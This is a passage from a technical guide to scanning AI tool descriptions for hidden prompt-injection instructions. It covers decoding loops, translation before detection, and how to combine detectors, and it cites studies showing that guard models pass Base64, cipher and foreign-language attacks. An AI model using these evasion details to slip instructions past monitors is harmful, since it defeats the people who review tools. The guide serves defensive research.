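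Decoding reaches a fixed point when none of the scanner's decoders changes the text any further. The text may still contain something in an encoding that the scanner can't decode.

### Which passages to decode

Decoding too many passages fills the views with gibberish, and decoding too few misses attacks. A scanner can usually tell real encoded text from a coincidence by checking whether the decoded bytes are readable. A byte has 256 possible values, and 95 of them are printable ASCII characters, counting the space. If a passage is random, the chance that all b of its decoded bytes are printable is

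chance = (95/256)^b

Sixteen Base64 characters give 12 bytes, so the chance is (95/256)¹², or about 7 in a million. It changes quickly with length:

| Base64 characters | Decoded bytes | Chance that random characters give printable text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 12 | 7 in a million |
| 32 | 24 | 5 in 100 billion |

Suppose a registry holds 10,000 descriptions with ten random-looking strings each, such as sample keys or file identifiers. With a 16-character minimum, an average of about 0.7 of these 100,000 strings would decode into printable text by accident. The average would rise to about three if the scanner tried each string from four starting positions because the encoded part could begin at any of them. With a four-character minimum, it would be about 5,000 even without trying other positions. An accidental decoding causes a false alarm only if a detector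 flags the resulting gibberish.

Hexadecimal uses two characters for each byte, so a scanner needs a minimum length of 24 characters to get the same protection against chance matches as 16 characters of Base64. The printable-ASCII test also rejects decoded Russian or Chinese text. A scanner can instead accept any valid UTF-8 text that consists mostly of letters, but this looser test will accept more strings that pass by chance.

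*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast filter for chatbot prompts that uses a much weaker test. According to its formula, a prompt may contain Base64 if any four characters in a row belong to the Base64 alphabet, which is true of almost every English sentence. Even checking that the decoded text is printable would not rule out words like "fish", which decodes to `~+!`, or "city", which decodes to `r+r`. The filter marks decoded text with the word "DECODED" before classifying it. If the program follows the published formula, this marker would appear on nearly all prompts.

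*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) uses a stricter test. The input must reach a minimum length, a minimum share of its characters must belong to the Base64 alphabet, and the decoding must succeed. The minimum share has to be high, since 22 of the 27 characters in the plain English "Lists tides at one harbour." qualify. But because the test measures the whole input, a high minimum misses an encoded sentence inside a longer English description. The detector also discards the original text after decoding it. Testing each run of characters separately and keeping the original avoids both problems.

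A scanner that requires a run of at least 16 characters misses encoded messages shorter than 12 bytes, and an author could evade it by breaking a long passage into short pieces. To limit this, the scanner can also join runs separated only by spaces or line breaks and test the joined run. Joined English words also make long runs, but they rarely decode to anything readable.

*InferD* (2026), a honeypot (decoy servers that attract attackers) imitating AI services, gives some idea of how a longer minimum works on real traffic. Its developers tried to decode every stretch of at least 32 bytes in 24,192 stored requests, tried four decompression formats on each result, and ran a second pass for nested Base64. They found the same attacks as a separate set of rules that flagged suspicious requests on arrival. They also found three blocks that proved to be harmless PNG images, which users of a chat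 service had presumably attached to their messages.

### Why the loop needs limits

Without decompression, the loop would end by itself. Decoding a layer of Base64 shrinks a passage by a quarter, so a passage of 10,000 characters falls below the 16-character minimum after 23 rounds. But 23 rounds is a lot of scanning for one description, and no honest author needs more than one or two layers. Stopping after five rounds and reporting anything deeper would cause almost no missed or wrongly flagged tools.

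A scanner that tries every combination of decoded and undecoded passages produces 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, views of a description with 20 encoded passages. The loop above avoids this by putting all readable results back at once. Some passages can have two valid readings, because every hexadecimal string also consists of Base64 characters. A scanner that follows both readings at each of five layers produces 32 views. The readability check removes most of these, but the scanner should still limit the total number of views. If a model judges the text, the scanner can put the decoded passages in one prompt to reduce the number of calls.

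Compressed data is the biggest danger because decompression makes text longer. Gzip can shrink repetitive data by a factor of about a thousand. A Base64 passage of 10,000 characters holds 7,500 bytes, which could expand to about 7.5 million characters, and the result could contain another compressed block. The scanner should count the output while decompressing and stop at the limit, because an attacker can falsify any size declared in the file. Some specially built gzip files decompress to exact copies of themselves. A program that kept decompressing one would never finish, but the loop above decompresses each passage only once per round and puts back only readable text.

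*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoding loop for a different kind of scanner, in which a language model looks for malicious code in JavaScript packages. The loop prepares the packages for the model. In each round, the program parses the code, applies the decoders that match, and rewrites the source. In one example, it has to join several pieces of a string in the first round before it can recognise the result as Base64 in the second. The loop runs for at most 20 rounds and limits decompressed output to 8 MiB. The program also runs some of the package's own code in a sandbox, with time limits on each run, to recover hidden strings.

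When the program reaches a limit, it leaves that part of the source unchanged and continues. This keeps an attacker from blocking the whole scan with one file that takes a lot of computation, although the attacker can still force the program to run up to its limits. The model still receives the undecoded code. A gateway for tool descriptions can be stricter and reject the entry, because a legitimate description does not need to exceed the limits.

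The same loop failed on a malicious package whose code was compressed and then written in Base64. The Base64 decoder accepts a result only if it is valid JavaScript, and compressed bytes are not, so the loop skipped the block. A later step shortened the block because of its length, and the model's rating of how malicious the file was rose from 0.3 to 0.9. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of the encoded content. A scanner shouldn't depend on such luck, and can instead recognise common compressed formats by their first few bytes and decompress them before it checks for readable text, as the InferD developers did with four formats.

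Replacing the original text can also make detection worse. On the full set of 4,884 mostly small files tested by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, preprocessing raised the share of missed malicious files from 9.5% to 13.2% with one model in a multi-stage scanner. Decoding may not be the cause, because the preprocessing also removes code it classifies as irrelevant. A description scanner that also scans the raw text avoids the problem.

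### Failing to read and failing to act

If a detector passes an encoded attack, it may have been unable to read the text, or it may have read it and judged it safe. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two guards (classifiers that label messages to a chatbot as safe or unsafe). They gave each guard 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, in plain text and in 19 disguised forms. A sentence before each disguised request named the encoding. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each guard blocked.

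| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| Hexadecimal | 0 | 0 |
| Tag characters | 0 | 0 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Zero-width characters between letters | 83 | 71 |

In plain text, the guards blocked about 98 and 99 of the same harmful requests, but also 23 and 45 of the harmless ones. Neither guard blocked more than 2 harmful requests in any cipher or byte encoding, including Morse code and several letter-shift ciphers. A "safe" verdict on an encoded passage is therefore very weak evidence that the passage is harmless, because these guards may not have understood the text they labeled safe.

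To find out what information the guards had extracted from disguised text, Zhang and colleagues looked at the guards' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless requests from the activations for plain text, then applied it to the activations for disguised text. If the probe still separated the two groups, the activations must have carried some of the content.

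Probes of this kind can easily give misleading results. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, so a probe could score well by detecting length alone. In an ordinary significance test, the probe appeared to work on 17 of the 19 disguises for Llama Guard 3 and on 12 for WildGuard. After Zhang and colleagues controlled for length, for encodings that the guards' base models could not decode, and for requests that the probe had already seen in training, only 3 remained for Llama Guard 3 and 4 for WildGuard.

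Zero-width text passed all these checks. Llama Guard 3 apparently read but still allowed about 8 of the 100 harmful requests, and WildGuard about 7. These figures are rough, ranging from 2 to 16 for Llama Guard 3 and from 2 to 14 for WildGuard across different splits of the data. The probe gave no usable signal for Base64 or hexadecimal. Zhang and colleagues call these cases unmeasured, because the guards might represent the content in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

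The two failures need different remedies. A guard that can't read the text needs a decoder, because more training on verdicts won't help it. A guard that reads the text and still allows it needs better training on what to block. Converting zero-width text to plain text would probably help in both cases, because these guards block nearly all of the same requests in plain text. But decoding won't help with an instruction that a detector would allow even in plain English.

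### Decoding with and without fine-tuning

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a decoder improves Llama Guard 3. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that runs a customer chatbot. They rewrote each of 1,879 harmful prompts with ten known attack methods. Three of the methods disguise the text with Base64, a letter-shift cipher or a translation into Zulu. The other seven use role-play, prompt templates or program code to get around the rules.

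The program tries to decode the whole prompt as Base64. If that fails, it runs a language detector and, if the text is Zulu, sends it to a translation service. Otherwise, the program tries each Caesar shift and keeps the first result that looks English.

This design has several shortcomings as a model for a description scanner. It makes one pass, so it doesn't find a second layer under the first. It treats the prompt as one unit, so a Base64 sentence inside an English description stays encoded. It also stops at the first method that applies, so it never translates Zulu text hidden in Base64. Given an ordinary French prompt, the published algorithm would try the letter shifts, looking for output that resembled English.

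Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Besides the decoder, the system included fine-tuning, in which they trained a small add-on to Llama Guard on 940 attack prompts. The table gives the share of attack prompts that each version blocked, averaged over all ten methods.

| Version | Attack prompts blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% |
| With the decoder | 76.23% |
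| With fine-tuning | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

The decoder adds 18.58 points to the original guard's blocking rate but only 1.74 points to the fine-tuned guard's. The paper's introduction instead gives rates of 91.67% and 92.09% for the fine-tuned guard without and with the decoder, a gain of 0.42 points. The table's figures are probably the right ones, because Yang and colleagues also report a score of 96.44% for the full system that combines its blocking and false-alarm rates. That score is impossible with a blocking rate of 92.09%, even with no false alarms.

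The gain without fine-tuning is close to the most that a decoder could achieve. Llama Guard alone blocked 2.55% of the Base64 prompts, 4.84% of the letter-shift prompts and 32.73% of the Zulu prompts, an average of about 13%. It blocked 81.64% of the same harmful prompts in plain English, so it missed most of the disguised ones because of their form. Because the disguised prompts made up three tenths of the test, an overall gain of 18.58 points would raise the average on them to about 75% if the decoder changed nothing else.

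The training data probably explains the small gain after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues drew the 940 prompts from all ten attack methods, so some were in Base64 or a cipher, and all 940 were labeled "unsafe". The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary English instructions. The guard could therefore score well by learning that encoded text is unsafe, without learning to read it. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this shortcut in the original guards, which rarely blocked text they hadn't read, so fine-tuning may have created it.

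A test with harmless text in Base64 would show whether the guard learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The combined scores imply false-alarm rates of about 0.1% without fine-tuning and 1% with it, but only on plain English. If the guard did learn this shortcut, it would flag the encoded "Tides at Dover" as readily as a real attack. It might also miss an encoding that was absent from its training data, while a decoding loop would only need one more decoder. For a scanner, an explicit rule that reports encoded text is better than a shortcut hidden in a classifier, because the operator can read and change the rule.

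Simple encodings are also faster to check. Checking for Base64 added 0.2 milliseconds to the guard's 333 milliseconds. The letter-shift step added 37 milliseconds because the program runs a language detector after each shift. Any English sentence is a candidate for this step, so the program can't rule text out with a quick test like the one for Base64. A scanner can reasonably try letter shifts once, outside the loop, but it can't cover every cipher, and an attacker can design one that no small filter can undo.

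Ahmed and colleagues report an even larger effect of decoding. Their filter caught 7 of 100 harmful Base64 prompts without the decoder and all 100 with it. The false-alarm rate is unclear because their figures conflict. The precision they report for their best classifier implies that it flagged about 6% of harmless prompts, but they also state that none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.03, far below the alarm threshold of 0.25.

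Both experiments used fully encoded prompts that made harmful requests to chatbots. A poisoned tool description could contain one encoded sentence among several harmless ones, so choosing which passages to decode matters more.

### Encoded text as a warning sign

A scanner can report encoded text even if the decoded text looks harmless. Encoding an instruction hides it from the person who approves the tool, so the scanner should rate a suspicious sentence as more severe if it was encoded than if it was in plain text. However, encoded text doesn't prove an attack, since a tool that handles Base64 files may include a short sample in its description, and a field may contain a small embedded image.

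Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless JavaScript package, with more than 5,000 downloads a week, that the language model flagged only because some of the package's code was embedded as Base64. Decoding helps in such cases because it lets the detectors judge the content. For images, the scanner can check the file's structure. The InferD developers confirmed that their three PNG files were valid and had no extra data after the end of the image, where an attacker could have put text.

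For English tool descriptions, the following responses seem reasonable, though nobody has measured how many false alarms they cause:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| URL encoding inside a web address | decode, scan and keep |
| Short passage that decodes to harmless text | scan and record |
| Complete image in a field meant for images | check the structure and record |
| Long passage that looks random and doesn't decode | ask a person |
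| Decoded text that a detector flags | reject |
| More than five layers, or output above the size limit | reject |
| Encoded text in a tool or parameter name | reject |

The scanner should judge whether a passage looks random by its mix of capitals, lowercase letters and digits. Otherwise a long ordinary word such as "internationalization" would count as an unreadable block. Sample keys and checksums will still trigger the fourth row, so an operator should exempt fields that regularly contain them.

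## Translating descriptions into one language before scanning

A rule that looks for "tides" won't match the Spanish "mareas", and a classifier trained on English may not recognise an instruction in Zulu. A scanner can translate such text into a pivot language before checking it, usually English because most rules and training examples are in English. Translation needs more safeguards than decoding, which restores the encoded text exactly, because a sentence can have more than one English translation and its meaning can be changed or lost.

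### The translation step

The scanner first works out whether a text is in English. If it isn't, a translation program produces an English copy, and the detectors read both versions. For example, "Muestra las mareas de un puerto" becomes "Shows the tides at a harbour". In outline:

```
translated_views(entry):
    for each text in (every cleaned field, all cleaned fields joined):
        if nearly every word is in an English word list: skip it
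        result = translate(text) into English, without fixing the source language
        if result is a refusal, very short or repetitive:
            report "translation failed"
        else:
            add clean(result) to views
    return views
```

The detectors still need the original, because a bad translation may have lost the instruction.

### When translation helps a detector

Suppose a detector flags a share r_E of malicious texts in English and a share r_O of the same texts in their original language. If a share p of the instructions survives translation, scanning only the translations catches about p × r_E of them. That beats scanning only the originals when

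p > r_O / r_E

In Yang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81.64% of harmful prompts in English and 32.73% in Zulu. A translator that preserved just over 40% of the prompts would therefore have improved on scanning the Zulu directly. For an English keyword rule, r_O is close to zero, so almost any translator helps. For a detector that reads both languages equally well, scanning even a perfect translation only matches scanning the original. As with any extra view, scanning both versions can't lower recall but may add false alarms.

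Guards differ widely in how much worse they perform outside English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a report on a platform for guard models, compares how well they detect harmful chatbot responses. The F1 scores range from 0 to 100 and combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 46.8 |
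| WildGuard | 74.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B version | 79.3 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 78.6 |

Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on many languages, so translating descriptions first helps it little. Translation could help WildGuard a lot with Arabic descriptions but only a little with Spanish ones.

DecipherGuard, Yang and colleagues' full system, blocked 76.33% of the Zulu prompts, 43.6 percentage points more than Llama Guard alone. That gain combines the effects of translation and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues published the separate effect of the decoding layer only as an average over all ten attack methods, so their figures don't show how much translation contributed to the Zulu result.

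The full system also blocked 98.74% of the same prompts in Base64, 22 points more than in Zulu. Mistranslation and errors in language detection may each explain part of the gap. If the detector mistook Zulu for the closely related Xhosa, the program would skip translation. The scanner outlined above avoids this failure because it checks only whether the text is English.

### How language changes a guard's verdict

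Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that read a user's request and an agent's actions so far, then allow or block the agent's next tool call. They translated the user's request in 1,220 labelled steps into five languages and left every tool call and tool output unchanged, so any change of verdict came from the language of the request or from chance. To estimate chance, they measured how often each guard changed its verdict when only the spacing of the request changed, and subtracted that rate from the rate for translated requests.

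The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size).

| Guards | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four built to guard agents | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| All nine | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

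The specialised guards changed their verdicts most, probably because their developers trained them on English material. The results of the strongest commercial models changed by about one point at most. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it.

Translating a request can make a guard block harmless steps as well as miss attacks. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless steps, with increases of up to 5 points. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost significant recall, by at most 7.4 points. Individual requests can change much more than these averages. After one request for a Paris hotel was translated into Turkish, one guard blocked 92% of its steps, up from 12%.

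These results are weak evidence of how many foreign-language instructions a description scanner would miss, because the tool text stayed in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request, so its stability is no evidence that it reads Amharic well.

The study points to mixed languages as a possible source of false alarms. Some guards changed their verdicts most often when the request was in another language but the agent's notes repeated the English original. A manifest with English tool names and Turkish descriptions contains a similar mixture, which a small guard might treat as suspicious. As a possible remedy, Demirkiran and Ernstberger mention translating the request before the guard reads it, but they did not test this.

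### Causes of the gap between languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the reasons why a model behaves less safely in some languages. They gave 61 configurations of commercial models 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages and recorded whether the models refused. They then modelled the chance of a safe answer as

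P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values. In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". A scanner's translator can make the same kind of error in the other direction, and a single error is enough to hide an instruction, even if the translator is good on average.

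An accurate translation can also weaken a prompt. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to things specific to the United States, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. Because the sample is small, Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a plausible cause.

Of the 61 configurations, 22, including every Grok and DeepSeek one, gave unsafe answers most often in English. Answers in less common languages varied more between repeated runs. The experiment measured models' own refusals, and a model that judges text for a scanner may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, a single verdict on a Javanese description is less reliable than one on an English description.

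### Texts that are hard to translate

Four kinds of text are difficult for a language detector, a translator or both:

| Kind of text | Harmless example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | "Port" | could be English, French or Polish |
| Two languages in one sentence | "Lists tides im Hafen von Dover" | labelled English, so the German stays |
| Romanized | "vremya priliva" (Russian for the time of high tide) | detector expects Cyrillic letters |
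| Code | a Spanish comment in a sample command | translator leaves code unchanged |

Many parameter descriptions are only one or two words long, which gives language detectors little evidence because they work from letter sequences and common words. Translating all the fields together supplies context, but the scanner should also translate longer fields separately in case they are in different languages. Several short fields together can hold an instruction that would not fit in one.

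Text that mixes languages is hard for translators as well as detectors. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation adds errors and shifts in meaning, especially in dialects and mixed-language text, and is not "a neutral preprocessing step". A word list catches more mixed-language text than a language detector does, because it can flag two or three unknown words in an otherwise English description. It also catches romanized words, but it flags product names and technical terms too. Translating those is unnecessary, but it causes a false alarm only if a detector then flags the translation.

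Romanized text has no fixed spelling, so a translator trained on standard spelling may fail on it. Some multilingual classifiers have the same weakness. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that Astroware AI trained partly on machine translations into 46 languages other than English. The developers told the translator to write Hindi in Devanagari, never in Latin letters. They state that the classifier only partly covers attacks that mix languages, such as Hindi and English.

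The scanner should extract comments and quoted strings from code and translate them, since sample commands don't need to work in a copy used only for detection. But it should keep file paths, web addresses and identifiers exactly as they are. Rashidi's keyword filter, for instance, requires a commanding phrase and a sensitive term in the same text. If the translator alters the term, the filter finds only the phrase in the translation and only the term in the original, so it passes both. Demirkiran and Ernstberger accepted a translated request only if quoted strings, file names, addresses, dates and amounts were unchanged, and a program can make the same check for a scanner.

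### Translators that polish, refuse or obey

Language models tend to produce tidy, formal prose whatever they translate. The HaloGuard developers saw blunt internet messages come back as polished sentences. Translating a tool description could do more harm by removing an instruction. For example, the Spanish "Consulta siempre antes la tabla de mareas" means "Always check the tide table first", but a loose translator might write "The tide table is always available", which contains no instruction for a detector to find.

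To catch such changes, the HaloGuard developers had a second model compare each translated harmful request with its source and reject any translation that softened or summarised it. In an Amharic trial, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate. The developers then turned this step off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. A scanner that relied on such a verifier would get the least help from it in the languages where translation is weakest.

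Safety-trained models may also refuse to translate harmful text. If the scanner passes the refusal to its detectors as the translation, they find nothing wrong with it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxic comments, reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused some texts in every language tested, and that fine-tuning it on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in all of them. A scanner should record a refusal as a finding, since a model has little reason to refuse to translate a harmless description.

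A translator that is a language model could also obey the description instead of translating it. The description is part of its prompt, as it is for a model judge, so an instruction aimed at the translator could make it return a harmless sentence. The HaloGuard developers met milder confusion without any attacker, when models translated the prompt's own instructions or returned only "None". Besides scanning the original, an operator can take two precautions:

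- The translator should have no tools, so that obeying the text has no effect beyond a false translation.
- A program can compare the meaning of the two versions with a model such as LaBSE, which Zhang and colleagues used to measure translation quality, and report a low score.

A model trained only to translate should be much less likely than a general-purpose language model to follow instructions in the text it translates, but it covers some languages less well. In Meta's tests, the benefit of translating with NLLB, a dedicated translation model, depended more on the language and on translation quality than the benefit of translating with language models did.

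### Translation compared with multilingual classifiers

A classifier trained on many languages can scan the original text without translation. The Meta researchers compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that worked on the original language, using toxic comments in 17 languages. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

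| Classifier reading the original language | Languages where translation won |
|---|---|
| Trained on a different kind of text | 13 of 16 |
| Trained on the same kind of text | 3 of 7 |

Translation had more combinations to choose from, so picking the best one for each language after seeing the scores favours it. When the multilingual classifier was held fixed, translation still scored better in 12 of 16 languages. It helped more in languages with plenty of text on the web, where translators are better, so it helps least in the rare languages that guards also handle worst.

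The researchers also used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. It was more accurate on translations than on originals in 6 of 7 low-resource languages (those with little available text). The model is small and dated, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest current models, but it is relevant to operators who run a small judge locally for privacy.

A command to an agent, such as one to read a file, should be easier to translate than an insult, which depends on culture and often has no direct equivalent. But tool descriptions may contain instructions aimed at the translator, which toxic comments rarely do. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* trained its classifiers on English tool descriptions, so the first row of the table applies to a developer who faces Thai descriptions.

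Specialised training can beat both. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard blocked 59% of unsafe English prompts but 50% of those in Southeast Asian languages. When the prompts also used known attack methods, it blocked 41%. They fine-tuned a model that already knew the region's languages, and it blocked 97% on their own benchmark.

Such training doesn't have to include every language. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trained a classifier with about 0.5 billion parameters on 13 languages and designed it to work in 100. It grouped languages that an existing multilingual model represents similarly and trained on one or two from each group. The classifier's average F1 score was 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven less common languages absent from its training data. On a set of mixed-language attack prompts, it scored 92.5, compared with 76.9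 for Llama Guard 3.

Most of the non-English tests, like the training data, were machine-translated from English, which probably inflates the classifier's scores. It scored only 56.8 on a set of naturally collected texts about local cultures. Bansal and Mishra have published only the smaller version, which has about half as many parameters and usually scores a few points lower.

F1 can also hide a high rate of false alarms. The HaloGuard developers report both kinds of error for their smaller model:

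| Languages | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

A scanner with these error rates would flag two out of three harmless Hindi descriptions, so its high recall is useless. The larger HaloGuard model still flagged 60.7% of harmless Indic prompts. An early version flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" because the developers translated only the harmful training examples, and the model learned to treat Chinese script as a sign of harm. Anyone who adds translated poisoned descriptions to a training set should also translate harmless ones.

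The multilingual classifier usually needs less compute, since it reads each description once. Bansal and Mishra report that theirs is more than ten times faster than large guard models. Translation needs a second model and then another pass by every detector. Yang and colleagues measured a median of 0.5 extra milliseconds for their Zulu step, but only about one in twelve prompts was in Zulu, so the figure mostly reflects language detection. A scanner can save compute by translating only text that isn't English and storing the result until the description changes.

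Privacy depends on where the models run. A cloud translation service receives the full description, which is harmless for descriptions in a public registry but can reveal a company's internal tools. An operator can keep the text in-house by running a translator locally, such as Meta's 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model, or by running a small multilingual classifier.

Translation and multilingual classifiers cover different weaknesses, so an operator with many non-English tools has reason to use both. Translation lets English keyword rules work on non-English descriptions. A multilingual classifier doesn't help those rules, but it reads the original, so translation errors don't affect it. A strong multilingual judge should also read the original, and the translation too if the budget allows.

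An English-only registry can simply ask authors for English descriptions and flag everything else. In a multilingual registry, a description entirely in Japanese is normal, but a single Zulu sentence in an otherwise English description has few innocent explanations, so a scanner should report it even if the translation looks harmless.

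## Combining rules, classifiers and model judges

After cleaning, decoding and translation, a scanner has several versions of each description and usually more than one detector to run on them. The detectors will often disagree. For example, a keyword rule may flag a sentence that a classifier scores as harmless, or a model judge may flag an instruction that no rule covers. The scanner needs a fixed way to combine these results into one decision.

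### Ways to combine verdicts

| Method | The scanner raises an alarm if | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any | at least one detector fires | highest recall, most false alarms |
| All | every detector fires | fewest false alarms, lowest recall |
| Weighted score | the weighted sum of the scores passes a threshold | depends on the weights |
| Cascade | a cheap detector is confident, or an expensive one flags a case the cheap one found doubtful | fewer expensive calls |

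Under the "any" rule, an attack gets through only if every detector misses it:

recall (any) = 1 − P(all detectors miss a malicious item)

largest single false-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate (any) ≤ sum of the false-positive rates

The bound in the second line also applies when one detector runs on several views. Running three detectors on four views makes twelve checks, and each can add false alarms. Under the "all" rule, recall is at most the lowest recall of any single detector, and the false-positive rate is limited in the same way.

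The chance that every detector misses an attack depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose two detectors each catch 70 of 100 poisoned descriptions. If they miss the same 30, the pair still catches 70. If their misses are independent, both miss about 9 (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), and the pair catches about 91. If they never miss the same description, the pair catches all 100. A developer can't tell which case applies from each detector's recall alone, and has to count the descriptions that both miss.

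Detectors that use different evidence are more likely to miss different attacks. For example, *ToFu* (2026), a study of security testing for MCP tools, ran Cisco's rules and judge alongside a third analyzer, which compares each function's data flow with its documentation. Two keyword lists drawn from the same published attacks would probably miss mostly the same attacks.

### Overlap between rules and a judge

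*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, by researchers at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, reports overlap counts for 1,871 sessions with an MCP server from ACE, their collection of recorded agent sessions. In 731 of them, someone had tampered with the server and the attack took effect. The other 1,140 count as negatives.

The researchers ran the rules in Cisco's scanner offline and compared them with four other detectors. One was a judge, the open model Qwen3-80B. It received a description of common attacks, 14 labelled example sessions and the evidence from the session it had to judge. This table shows how the two sets of verdicts overlapped on the 731 attacks:

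| | Judge flags | Judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules flag | 75 | 41 |
| Rules miss | 460 | 155 |

The rules caught 116 attacks (15.9%) and the judge caught 535 (73.2%). Flagging a description when either detector flags it (the "any" rule) catches 576 attacks (78.8%), slightly more than the 77.4% expected if their errors were unrelated. Requiring both to flag it (the "all" rule) catches only 75 (10.3%).

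The rules had a false-positive rate of 16.3% and the judge 7.3%. The overlap counts cover only the attacks, so the false-positive rate for the "any" rule could be from 16.3% to 23.6%. Adding the rules to the judge raises recall by 5.6 points and the false-positive rate by 9 to 16 points.

These figures don't predict how well a judge would do on tool descriptions alone, because Qwen's input also included the agent's conversation and a summary of what the tools did on the computer while they ran. A scanner that works before installation has neither. Across the whole ACE collection, the judge's AUC was 0.835 with all the evidence and 0.676 without the summary.

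The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the tampered servers came from 82 distinct malicious modifications that the researchers ran many times. Most of these modifications changed only server code that a manifest scanner does not read. A few modifications could account for much of the overlap.

### Whether an extra detector is worth adding

The comparison also included XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. It scored each session from 86 numbers, most of them based on counts of file, process and network operations. It caught 674 of the 731 attacks (92.2%) and had a false-positive rate of 3.8%.

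Adding Cisco's rules under the "any" rule catches eight more attacks, raising recall to 93.3% (682 attacks), but also adds at least 140 false alarms, raising the false-positive rate to between 16.3% and 20.1%. Lowering XGBoost's own alarm threshold works better, reaching 93.6% recall at a false-positive rate of 4.9% without any rules. The researchers picked that threshold on the same sessions, so the result may be slightly optimistic, but the difference in false alarms is large.

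XGBoost also used runtime evidence, and its training data included other attacks of the same kinds. When the researchers excluded a whole family of attacks from training, its AUC was 0.850.

A useful way to evaluate an extra detector is to look only at the items that the existing detector passes. If the extra detector fires no more often on the missed attacks than on the harmless items, it can't tell them apart. For Cisco's rules, the ACE figures give:

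| Existing detector | Attacks it missed | Share of those that the rules flag | Share of passed negatives that the rules flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge | 196 | 21% | 10–18% |
| XGBoost | 57 | 14% | 13–17% |

The rules add a little information to the judge and practically none to XGBoost. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on records of what the tools did, gained even less, catching 717 attacks alone and 718 with the rules.

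### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a registry holds 10,000 tools and 1% of them are poisoned. The table applies the ACE rates to those 100 poisoned tools and 9,900 harmless ones.

| Detector | Poisoned tools found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 16 | about 1,600 |
| Judge alone | 73 | about 720 |
| Rules or judge | 79 | 1,600–2,300 |
| Rules and judge | 10 | 0–720 |
| XGBoost alone | 92 | about 380 |
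| Rules or XGBoost | 93 | 1,600–2,000 |

About 1% of the alarms from the rules alone are genuine, which is no better than picking tools at random. The judge alone reaches about 9%. The "any" combination lowers the judge's share to between 3% and 5%, so a reviewer would have to check at least 20 flagged tools for each poisoned one.

The false-alarm figures for the rules may be overestimates for a real registry. The 1,140 negatives include sessions in which a tampered tool was present but its attack never took effect. An alarm on such a tool would be useful to a registry, but the comparison counts it as false.

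*MalTool* (2026), a study of agent tools with malicious code, found a much lower false-positive rate for Cisco's scanner in a different configuration that used a language model. The scanner flagged 7 of 1,147 harmless repositories (0.6%), but it caught only about 36% of the malicious tools. Because the false-positive rate varies so much between collections and settings, an operator should measure it on descriptions from the registry they scan.

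### Six scanners under the "any" rule

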